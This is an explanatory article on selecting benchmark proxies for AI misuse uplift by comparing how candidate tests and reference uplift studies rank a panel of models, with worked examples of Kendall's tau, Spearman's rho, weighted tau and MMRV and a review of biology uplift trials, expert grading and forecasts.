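# Choosing Evaluation Proxies for Unmeasurable AI Risks by Ranking Agreement

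## What misuse uplift is and why it needs a stand-in

Choosing an evaluation proxy by ranking agreement means picking a stand-in for the *target quantity*, a property of AI models that an evaluator wants to know but nobody can measure directly. The evaluator scores the same group of models on several tests, ranks the models by each test, and keeps the test whose ranking is closest to the ranking on the target quantity.

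Work on AI risk often tries to measure *misuse uplift*, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. The comparison matters because a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found adds little danger, however alarming its answers look. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly frames the question as what risk the model adds beyond the tools an actor already has.

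### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Suppose 100 untrained people attempt a task with only the internet and 2 succeed, while 6 of another 100 similar people succeed with a language model as well. If p₀ is the success rate without the model and p₁ is the rate with it, uplift can be measured as the difference p₁ − p₀, here 4 percentage points, or as the ratio p₁/p₀, here 3. Suppose also that of 100 trained specialists, 60 succeed without the model and 75 with it, a difference of 15 points and a ratio of 1.25. Both measures are valid, but the novices gained more by ratio and the specialists gained more by difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, predicts a similar pattern among real actors: states and similarly equipped groups may get less relative uplift because they start from a high base, but a modest improvement for them could matter more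 in absolute terms.

Both forms rank models in the same order if every model is tested with the same kind of people, on the same task and with the same p₀, because both rise with p₁. The orders can differ when p₀ varies, as it does when the figures come from different studies.

Published uplift figures differ in what they measure as well as in their baselines. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists an uplift of 1.82× for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, calculated as a ratio of scores on written protocols. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.16× for novices answering biology questions, but this is a ratio of odds, p/(1 − p). Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a difference of about 12 points and a plain ratio of about 3.4. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*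 reports a multiplier of 2.2 for novices, which compares completion times on hacking challenges and was not statistically significant. Because these multipliers measure different things, sorting models by them would produce a meaningless order.

A model's misuse uplift depends on the user, the task and the tools the user could use instead, so an evaluator has to fix all three before saying which of several models gives the most uplift.

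### Why nobody can measure it directly

The most obvious obstacle to measuring misuse uplift is that researchers cannot let volunteers carry out the harmful task, so they substitute safe tasks that call on similar skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work on five laboratory tasks over 39 sessions in eight weeks. About half of the novices had access to language models, and the rest had only the internet. Together the tasks model a workflow that has both medical and harmful uses, but the participants did them separately, in a laboratory that was already equipped. Hong and colleagues caution against reading the result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

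Real attempts at mass harm are, fortunately, too rare to supply statistics, and any that occurred would be hard to use as evidence. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, guesses in its post *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that the first offenders would probably be people who were almost capable without AI and got a little extra help. Investigators would then have to show that the attempt would have failed without the model.

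This is the general problem of causal inference. Each person *i* has two potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) with the model and Yᵢ(0) without it, each equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure. The uplift for that person is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), but nobody ever observes both terms. A randomized controlled trial can still estimate the average uplift from the difference in success rates between people with and without the model, because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else. A *human uplift study* applies this design, or something close to it, to people with and without access to an AI model. Such a study can include only people who sign up and tasks that an ethics board will approve.

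Such studies are also slow. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says they are hard to execute well and can take months to plan and run. New models can come out in the meantime. During the trial by Hong and colleagues, developers released two in August 2025, when more than half the sessions were over, and the results were published the following February. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a new model came out halfway through data collection. Participants in both studies could choose among several models, so the uplift figures measure the effect of access to the whole set and cannot be used to rank the models in it. Anthropic has early access to its own models, but even it states in a September 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, that it may skip uplift trials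 for models that do not push the frontier.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, give the fullest account of the practical problems with human uplift studies. They interviewed 16 researchers who had run such studies, identified nine recurring obstacles, and sorted them by the kind of validity each one threatens. Some obstacles threaten two kinds.

Construct validity is how well a study's setup matches what the study is meant to measure. Misuse can take many routes, but a study can feasibly test only a few, so finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. AI is also now built into search engines and everyday software, so a control group with "the internet but no AI" may not reflect the alternative anyone really has.

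Internal validity concerns whether the model caused the gap between the groups. Members of the control group may secretly use a chatbot, or pick up tips from people who have one. Participants know whether they have the model, and their expectations can change how they work. Skill at using AI varies widely and may be uneven across the groups. Paskov and colleagues highlight a problem that is specific to language models and has little precedent in older trials. The treatment can change mid-study because a provider updates the model or its safety filters without announcing it. One interviewee described a growing number of refusals from what was nominally the same model.

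Uplift studies also have problems with external validity, which is whether their results carry over to other people, places and times. Researchers cannot recruit the malicious actors they care about, so they use students and professionals instead. Developers withhold details for commercial or security reasons, which leaves outsiders unsure what a published figure means. Users get better at working with AI every six months. If a reviewer asks about a newer model, the team would have to recruit new participants, since an uplift study, as one interviewee said, is "not a static benchmark that you can just re-run."

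Some of these obstacles affect a ranking more than others. An unrealistically weak control group inflates the uplift of every model compared with it but doesn't change their order. A silent update is worse because it alters one model and not the others. The wrong participants could also change the order, if one model suits beginners and another suits experts. Still, getting the order right is easier than getting the size right, which is much of the appeal of using ranks.

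Meeting this demand with trials would still be expensive. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group, which they expected to be enough to detect a large difference between people with access to models and people without. At that size, testing ten models against one shared control group would take eleven groups, or about 825 people. The difference between two similar models is presumably smaller than the difference between a model and no model, so even 825 people seems too few.

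### Benchmarks as candidate proxies

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators can run automatically on any model. SecureBio puts the cost of developing one at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for an uplift study with enough participants, and each later run costs a fraction of the development cost. Benchmarks are cheaper because they don't involve human participants, but without users and a control group, the score measures what a model can do by itself, not uplift. If an evaluator still considers using the score as a stand-in for the target, the score is a *candidate proxy*.

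In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that evaluations rest on the assumption that the measured tasks are a good proxy for real ones. They also stress that a score is only a lower bound on capability. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain type in a cybersecurity benchmark, but 71% with better scaffolding (the tools and instructions around the model). A candidate proxy therefore consists of both a benchmark and a way of running it.

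An early and widely used example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues released publicly in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, so random guessing scores about 25%. Specialists worked out how a model might help an attacker in each field, then wrote questions based on those scenarios. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question.

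A public collection of truly hazardous questions would help attackers, so Li and colleagues chose questions about knowledge that is a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of the dangerous knowledge, and removed whatever the experts flagged as sensitive. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark in which models carry out biology tasks as agents instead of answering multiple-choice questions, makes a similar compromise. Its design principles include covering capabilities of real concern while minimizing hazardous information. It also calls for precisely specified human baselines, because without them a score doesn't show what the model adds.

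Estimating misuse uplift from a WMDP score takes two inferences. The first is from a model's answers to the public questions to its grasp of the hazardous knowledge next to them, and the second is from the model's knowledge to a person's success. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the second inference is more reliable for low scores than for high ones. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help much, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a sequence of steps that works.

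Li and colleagues tested the first gap using 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. They compared the accuracy of a small open model, Zephyr-7B, on the withheld and public questions, both before and after "unlearning," a procedure that removes chosen knowledge from a model. The two accuracies were similar each time, and they concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. That conclusion is fair, though one model in two states is weak evidence for it (an earlier version of the paper included a second model). But they also cite the same check as a demonstration that models with lower scores are less capable for malicious use. The check doesn't show this, because the withheld questions, though closer to the danger than the public ones, are still quiz questions, and no person attempted any task with a model's help.

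### The circularity problem

The WMDP check had a problem that affects every proxy for misuse uplift. To check whether a proxy follows the target, an evaluator must compare it with values of the target, but the evaluator needs a proxy only because those values are unavailable.

Developers with far more resources have the same problem. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic uses expert testing, uplift trials and automated benchmarks, but still finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The company also plans to retire one of its automated tests because it is increasingly concerned that the results are not meaningful proxies for what would work in reality.

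Evaluators usually settle for a *reference measure*, a costly or partial measurement that they take to be close to the target, such as an uplift study with safe tasks. They obtain it for a limited set of models, the *model panel*, score the same models on each candidate proxy, and see which proxy ranks the panel most nearly as the reference measure does. The panel models already have reference values, so the chosen proxy is useful for the next model, which gets only a proxy score. SecureBio proposes a similar approach under the name "correlates of uplift," after the blood markers that vaccine researchers use to estimate protection without waiting for infections. A few good trials could then serve as the reference for a much larger and cheaper program of benchmark monitoring. SecureBio also concedes that, for now, the link between benchmark scores and potential for harm is poorly understood.

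Using a reference measure doesn't remove the circularity, because the uplift study with safe tasks is itself a stand-in that nobody can check against real misuse, for the reasons above. Even if the proxy agreed well with the reference, and the reference with the target, the proxy might not agree with the target. On the usual scale of correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, both of the first two correlations can be 0.7 while the correlation between the proxy and the target is 0.

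## How a proxy is chosen by ranking agreement

To apply the rule, an evaluator needs a panel of n models, a reference value for each model, and scores for every model on each of K candidate proxies. Write r for the list of reference values and xₖ for the list of scores on candidate k. The evaluator computes an agreement coefficient for each candidate and keeps the candidate with the highest one:

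k* = argmaxₖ agreement(xₖ, r)

When a new model comes out, the evaluator ranks its k* score among the panel's scores and infers that the model ranks about the same on the target quantity.

Before comparing the measures, an evaluator has to make higher values mean more danger on all of them, for example by reversing a refusal rate. Taking the absolute value of the coefficient would do this automatically, but it would also allow a test on which more dangerous models do worse for no known reason.

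No paper appears to state this rule for AI risk in so many words. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, come closest. They propose a regression that predicts uplift from a weighted sum of benchmark scores:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight estimated from older models. A developer could then forecast the uplift of a minor new version from its benchmark scores and reserve human trials for spot checks and forecasts that cross a threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues add that this would reward the benchmarks that best predict uplift, which is also the idea behind the selection rule. But their method forecasts the size of the uplift and combines several benchmarks instead of keeping one. It is only a proposal, with no fitted weights. In their table of public uplift studies, no task has uplift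 ratios for more than three models, which is too few to estimate the weights of several benchmarks.

### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

*Kendall's tau* compares models two at a time. A pair of models is concordant if both measures put the same model higher, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The denominator is the total number of pairs, so τ runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) interprets τ by converting it to (τ + 1)/2, the chance that the proxy correctly orders a random pair. A τ of 0.80 means that the proxy orders 90% of pairs correctly.

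*Spearman's rho* is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of scores. If dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks and there are no ties, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Rho squares the differences in rank, so one model that moves four places lowers it as much as sixteen models that move one place each. Rho is usually higher than tau for the same pair of rankings, so comparing one candidate's rho with another's tau would be misleading.

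Suppose a reference measure ranks six models, A to F, from 1 (least dangerous) to 6 (most dangerous), and two candidate proxies rank them as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | τ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | | |
| Proxy P | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Proxy Q | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

P swaps B with C and E with F. That makes 2 discordant pairs out of 15, so τ = (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73. Four models each move one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. Q reverses the order of A, B and C, which makes 3 discordant pairs and gives τ = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60. Its Σd² is 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77.

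The rule picks P with either coefficient. But P ranks E as the most dangerous model, when F is, while Q ranks the three most dangerous models correctly and misorders only the three safest. An evaluator who wants to know which model most needs safeguards would be better off with Q.

### Ties

Ties are common in practice, because a benchmark may be so hard that several models score zero or so easy that several get everything right. The usual correction to tau, known as τ_b, is

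τ_b = (C − D) / √((n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂))

where n₀ is the total number of pairs and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tied pairs on each measure. For rho, tied models share the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy. Ndzomga uses both conventions. *EvalBuilder* (2026), a study of benchmarks built by language models, has a stricter one. It reports the share of pairs in the right order, leaves out pairs that are tied on the reference, and counts a tie on the proxy as an error.

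The choice of convention can change which proxy is chosen. A proxy R might be too hard for A, B and C, which all score zero, but put D, E and F in the right order above them. R then has 12 concordant pairs, no discordant ones and 3 ties, so τ_b = 12/√(12 × 15) = 0.89, well above P's 0.73. By the stricter count, P scores higher, with 13 of 15 pairs right (87%) to R's 12 (80%). R is arguably the better choice for finding dangerous models, since it never puts a safer model above a more dangerous one. Evaluators should settle the convention before they see which proxy scores higher under it.

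### Weighting the errors that matter

One response to the problem with P is to count errors near the dangerous end more heavily. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, does this by giving each pair of items its own weight. Different measures of a Wikipedia page's importance agree closely about the top pages, but tau can still be low because the measures order millions of obscure pages almost at random. Tau between two of these measures, the number of incoming links and PageRank, was 0.75 overall but 0.31 among pages with one or two incoming links. Vigna builds on average precision correlation, an earlier measure with the same aim that assumes there are no ties.

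Without ties, the weighted tau is the total weight of the concordant pairs minus that of the discordant pairs, divided by the total weight of all pairs. In the six-model example, F could have a weight of 1, E 1/2, D 1/3, and so on down to 1/6 for A, and each pair's weight could be the sum of its two models' weights. The 15 pairs then have a total weight of 12.25. P's two errors weigh 1.95, mostly because of the swap at the top, and Q's three errors weigh 1.23. The weighted tau is therefore 0.68 for P and 0.80 for Q, so the rule now picks Q. Steeper weights would emphasize the top of the ranking even more, but the result would then depend on very few pairs.

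Another response is to count an error by how far apart the two models really are. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, wanted to know whether a cheap simulator ranks robot control programs as real robots would. They objected that Spearman's rho treats every swap of neighbors alike, even if one swap involves two programs with nearly equal success rates and another involves two that are far apart. Their alternative is the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV):

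violation(i, j) = |rᵢ − rⱼ| if the proxy and the reference order i and j differently, otherwise 0

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

Each model's error is the largest gap on the reference between it and any model that the proxy misorders it with. The formula averages these errors over all models, and zero is the best score.

Suppose the reference uplifts of A to F are 2, 3, 4, 10, 12 and 30 percentage points. P's swap of E and F is an 18-point error for both models, and its MMRV is (1 + 1 + 18 + 18)/6 = 6.3. Q misorders only models that are 1 or 2 points apart, and its MMRV is 0.8. But if the uplifts are 2, 8, 14, 20, 29 and 30, P scores 2.3 and Q scores 5.0, so P is again the better proxy. P's mistake about the most dangerous model is serious if F is far more dangerous than E, and trivial if they are about equal, but tau and rho are the same in both cases.

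The drawback of MMRV is that it needs trustworthy reference values, not just a reference order. An evaluator who has only a list ranked by experts can use a weighted tau but not MMRV.

### Why use ranks

The simplest reason to compare ranks is that the scores have different units, such as a percentage of correct answers for a benchmark and a ratio for an uplift study. Ordinary correlation on the raw values measures how well a straight line fits, so it is lower when a proxy rises with the target along a curve. Tau and rho stay the same under any rescaling that keeps the order. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) gives the same reason for using them, that ranks remove the dependence on raw scores.

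Rankings also seem to change less than scores do when the test set-up changes. Ndzomga studied whether a subset of a benchmark's tasks can stand in for the whole, using eight agent benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. For each split of the data, Ndzomga chose tasks using some agents and then predicted the full-benchmark results of others. Rho measured how well the predictions ranked the agents. R² measured how close the predicted scores were to the actual scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average score.

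Across the five ways of splitting the data, rho stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 while R² fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.54. The 0.54 came from random splits, which don't involve any particular change of set-up, so it is more informative to look at what happened when the scaffold changed. When the held-out agents could share a scaffold with the others, rho was 0.95 and R² was 0.90. When Ndzomga held out a whole scaffold at a time, rho was still 0.92 but R² was only 0.65. On one web-browsing benchmark, R² went negative while rho stayed above 0.90.

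A likely explanation is that a new scaffold often raises or lowers all models' scores together, which makes the predicted scores wrong but preserves the order. A scaffold that helped some models much more than others would disrupt both. The figures are also optimistic because they use the best task-selection method for each benchmark (averaged over methods, rho was 0.85 to 0.91) and because the proxy was part of the benchmark it had to predict. The result supports preferring ranks to scores, but it doesn't show that rankings will agree between measures as different as a multiple-choice quiz and a laboratory trial. Ranks also omit how dangerous each model is, which matters when setting a limit.

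### Two cases where the target can be measured

The rule is easiest to check in fields where researchers can measure the target. An early example from computer vision is *Ranking Models in Unlabeled New Environments* (Sun, Hou and colleagues, 2021), where the task was to recognize the same person in pictures from different cameras. The paper considers how to choose the best of many trained models for a new set of cameras when the new images have no labels. It proposes ranking the models on another, labeled dataset and using that ranking instead.

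To test this, they took 280 models trained on one dataset and used a second, labeled dataset as the target. The obvious proxy, a held-out part of the training dataset, did worst. Its ranking agreed poorly with the target's (ρ = 0.32, τ = 0.23), and the model it ranked first was 5.5% less accurate on the target than the best one available. Three other datasets had ρ values of 0.53, 0.78 and 0.82. The highest was for PersonX, which consists of computer-generated people. These conditions favored the rule, however, because the proxies and the target shared a task and a scoring method, and there were more models than any uplift study will have.

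The more recent case concerns language models, which developers often judge by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict ordinary text. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for a better predictor of performance on hard reasoning problems. They fed each model worked solutions written by stronger models and recorded statistics about its predictions at every token (a word or part of a word), such as whether the solution's next token was the model's top guess. They averaged each of ten such statistics in eight ways, which gave 80 candidate proxies.

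The panel had 18 models, and the targets were accuracies on six benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. In each trial, Patel and colleagues chose a proxy using four benchmarks and a random 60% of the models, then compared its ranking of all 18 models with their rankings on the other two benchmarks. The mean rho was 0.81 for the chosen proxies and 0.36 for loss.

The 0.81, however, came from a learned combination of the candidates. Keeping the single proxy with the highest mean rho, which is the rule described here, gave 0.54. Even the best single proxy chosen with access to all the answers reached only 0.62, while a weighted sum of just three proxies reached 0.78 on held-out benchmarks. The rule beat loss, but most of the improvement came from combining proxies. This suggests that evaluators of misuse uplift should consider combinations too, if they ever have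 enough reference data to fit the weights.

Loss was also a useful baseline, because a high ρ is less impressive if a trivial candidate does nearly as well. *RehearsalBench* (2026) includes a similar check. The benchmark tests whether models can predict the effects of changes inside companies, and its ranking of 12 models agreed closely with their ranking on real changes (ρ = 0.92, or 0.73 without two changes at US banks). Sorting the models by price alone put 67% of pairs in the right order.

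None of these targets was truly unmeasurable. A closer parallel to misuse uplift is predicting how much a treatment will help each individual. The error in that prediction is unobservable because one of the two potential outcomes, with or without treatment, is always missing. *Asymmetrical Latent Representation for Individual Treatment Effect Modeling* (2025) uses tau and rho to compare several proxies for this error on a test dataset where the error can be calculated. The paper stresses that such a comparison is possible only in retrospect, so choosing a proxy in a real case means assuming that the test dataset was similar enough.

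### Other ways to choose a proxy

**Resemblance.** Most proxies for dangerous capabilities, including WMDP, were chosen for their content. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest measuring how closely the safe tasks used in uplift studies resemble the dangerous ones. They describe each task by 18 features, such as the expertise and tools it needs, and compute a similarity between the safe task and the dangerous one. A formula then converts the similarity into a probability that uplift on the two tasks will correlate at least modestly (0.25 or more). In their worked example, a similarity of 0.78 gives a probability of 0.88. But they made up the formula's parameters for illustration, and with those parameters even a similarity of zero would give 0.68. To estimate real parameters, they would need pairs of tasks with known uplift on both, so this approach also depends on measured agreement.

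The proxy that most resembles the target is sometimes also the one with the highest ranking agreement. Sun and colleagues found that the more a dataset's images differed statistically from the target's, the less its ranking of models agreed with the target's (a correlation of −0.88). They used this relationship to build proxies for targets without labels, where they couldn't compute ranking agreement.

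A proxy chosen by ranking agreement may not resemble its target in content. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika et al., 2026) searched existing tests for cheap questions that predict scores on four expensive agent benchmarks, selecting them partly by how well each question's results matched the benchmark's ranking of a 14-model panel. With 100 questions per benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings of held-out models had an average rho of 0.81. One of the four benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, tests whether models can fix bugs in real software and involves no images. Yet many of the questions selected for it were about visual puzzles and web pages, because those best separated the strongest models, while most of the panel could already answer the coding questions. The visual questions may work because general capability raises both scores, though agreement was weakest on this benchmark, at 0.67.

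**Expert judgment.** Evaluators can also ask specialists which tests would tell them most about a danger. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies on such judgment when it posits that a dangerous capability is highly correlated with the knowledge a model can convey. That may well be true, but it assumes the correlation that the ranking rule would measure. Experts can reason about how an attack would work and don't need a panel of models, but they disagree with one another. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a Nuclear Threat Initiative report in which specialists differed widely on how much AI adds to biological risk. Experts are probably most useful for drawing up the list of candidates, which also keeps out tests that could be chosen only by luck.

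Benchmarks can also be compared with each other instead of with people's judgments. *Benchmark^2* (2026) scores a benchmark by its average tau with the other benchmarks in its field, and treats anything above 0.7 as high consistency. This method needs no reference measure, but it would give a low score to a benchmark that measured something important that the others missed.

A proxy can also be useful if failing it shows that a model is safe. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that this requires assuming a model that can't do the proxy task also can't do the dangerous one. An attack route that the evaluators didn't think of would break the argument, since a model might fail the proxy and still succeed by that route. Barnett and Thiergart think the assumption could be justified for misuse by people, if evaluators understand the threat as well as the attackers do.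 They see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, which might succeed by methods no human would use.

Rule-out logic has a different requirement from ranking agreement. A test of a basic skill that every attack needs might rule out weak models, but it can't rank the panel if every model passes. A quiz might rank the whole panel correctly even though its lowest scorer can still help an attacker. Rule-out logic is better for showing that one particular model is safe, provided its assumption holds. Ranking agreement doesn't need such a strict link between the tasks, but it supports only comparisons between models.

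### The argument as five premises

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and the selection rule can be treated in the same way. What the evaluator observes is that one proxy ranks the panel much as the reference measure does. The conclusion is that its score on a new model can guide a decision about misuse. To get from one to the other, the evaluator needs five premises:

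1. The reference ranking resembles the target's. Otherwise the rule may find an excellent proxy for a safe laboratory exercise and a poor one for real misuse.
2. The agreement reflects more than a hidden factor. If general capability explains all of it, a test of visual puzzles could do as well as a test of biology.
3. The agreement is not an accident of a small sample. Six models make only 15 pairs, and with enough candidates one of them will match the reference by chance.
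4. The agreement will hold for new and changed models. Song and colleagues give this as the main limitation of their method, which may do worse on models unlike those in the panel.
5. A ranking is enough for the decision. The most dangerous model on a panel may still be harmless, and the least dangerous may already be too dangerous to release.

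## Where the reference ranking comes from

The first premise is that the reference measure ranks models much as the target would. Evaluators can draw on four kinds of reference evidence: trials on safe laboratory tasks, trials on questions or written plans, grades from experts, and forecasts. Each leaves out part of real misuse, but a more basic problem is that most of this evidence can't be used to rank models because it doesn't give a separate value for each one.

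### Safe laboratory tasks

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public experiment on whether language models help novices with physical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 novices to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

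Only 4 people with models (5.2%) and 5 without (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a large reduction or more than a doubling. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, warns in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing such a result. Success was more common on single tasks, where model users usually did better. They led 69% to 55% on cell culture and 18% to 12% on virus production, but trailed 16% to 18% on DNA assembly.

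After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks at once. It estimated an uplift ratio of 1.42 on a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and a probability of about 86% that access to AI models helped at all. A modest benefit therefore looks likely and a very large one does not, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

The trial supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, kept the tasks separate, and simplified the DNA task. If models differ mainly in how well they help with the parts of the work that the trial left out, a ranking from this kind of trial would not show that difference.

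It also measured how well people used the models. Participants had four hours of training, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit whose staff helped run the trial, is unsure whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. Users' inexperience could distort a ranking by lowering some models' results more than others'.

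*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) provides some evidence of this. The researchers re-examined the chat transcripts and lab notebooks to find where model users failed at the DNA task. In the original coding, 56 participants had requested the right DNA fragments but only 12 succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had also requested several wrong fragments. The notebooks showed that only 33 people used the right fragments in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method.

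The success rate at the hands-on step was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), not 12 out of 56 (21%). The 41% may be too high for novices in general, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, bad advice from the models seems to explain much of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better.

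This partly supports the premise, because it suggests that a laboratory trial could detect differences between models. But a ranking based on novices would favor models that work well even with bad prompts. A skilled attacker writes better prompts and might get the most help from a different model.

### Questions and written plans

Trials that test people on questions cost less and produce much clearer results. Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI and at SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background worked through the written questions over two months, and 47 with science and programming experience took the coding and other long tasks. The odds ratio was 4.16 in favor of model users (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

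On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark about troubleshooting laboratory work, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without. Models helped on every task set except a long virology design problem, where model users scored 53% and the control group 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the key research paper, so nobody had to search for it.

The models in this study were of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. They helped a great deal with answering questions, but the models in the laboratory trial made no detectable difference to its main outcome. An evaluator who uses a question trial as the reference assumes that the models that help most with questions would also help most in the laboratory. That may be true, but nobody has tested it.

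The reference measure can also overlap with the proxy it is used to judge. Developers already use VCT as an automated benchmark. If the reference measures how well people answer VCT questions with each model's help, and a candidate proxy measures how well each model answers them alone, the two will agree partly because the questions are the same. An evaluator could use different questions for the reference, although two sets of virology questions would still have much in common.

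The two rankings could differ even on identical questions. Models working alone often outperformed the people using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, the scores were 61% and 42%. The order reversed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where novices with models scored 28% and the best model scored 21%. Since users often didn't get the models' full performance, a slightly weaker model that explains its answers well might give a novice more uplift than a stronger one.

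Question sets also stop separating models as the models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative. Recent gains came mostly from a smaller group of difficult tasks, which in theory are also the tasks relevant to real risk. A reference measure made of the easier tasks would give the newest models nearly the same score, and those are the models an evaluator most needs to rank.

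Writing a plan is closer to misuse than answering quiz questions. In one trial described in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. But the biologists never carried out their protocols, and Anthropic emphasizes that even a perfect one would be hard to execute.

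### Expert grading and forecasts

Experts can also grade a model's help directly. For the same system card, more than a dozen specialists tried to plan an attack with Mythos Preview and rated its uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (insights that few experts could offer). The median rating was 2, two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

A scale this coarse would produce many ties in a panel of models. The ratings also depend on what the expert can judge. Several specialists concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least, but one cautioned that people may be worse at spotting errors outside their own field. If so, a model that gives wrong answers confidently could rank above a cautious model that gives correct ones. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment,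 Anthropic's case that the model can't replace rare weapons expertise relies mostly on such judgments, in the form of weaknesses that people observed while testing it.

Expert opinion and automated tests can rank the same two models differently. For Anthropic's June 2026 system card, an outside panel from the consulting firm Deloitte judged Claude Mythos 5 more capable overall than Mythos Preview. Three automated virology scores put it slightly lower:

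| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Anthropic attributes the newer model's lower long-form scores to its shorter answers, which skip small steps that earn points, and doesn't regard the lower scores as a real loss of ability. That is plausible. But if the panel is the reference, all three tests rank this pair incorrectly, and Anthropic had to decide which evidence to believe before it could call the tests wrong.

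Forecasts are the cheapest reference of all. Before the laboratory trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median predictions for completing all three core tasks:

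| | Internet only | Internet and models | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Superforecasters predicted both success rates most accurately, and virologists least accurately. But dividing the medians suggests that the virologists expected the smallest uplift ratio, which was closer to the actual figure. This may be chance, since there were only 17 virologists, but it shows that someone can misjudge how hard a task is without being equally wrong about how much AI helps.

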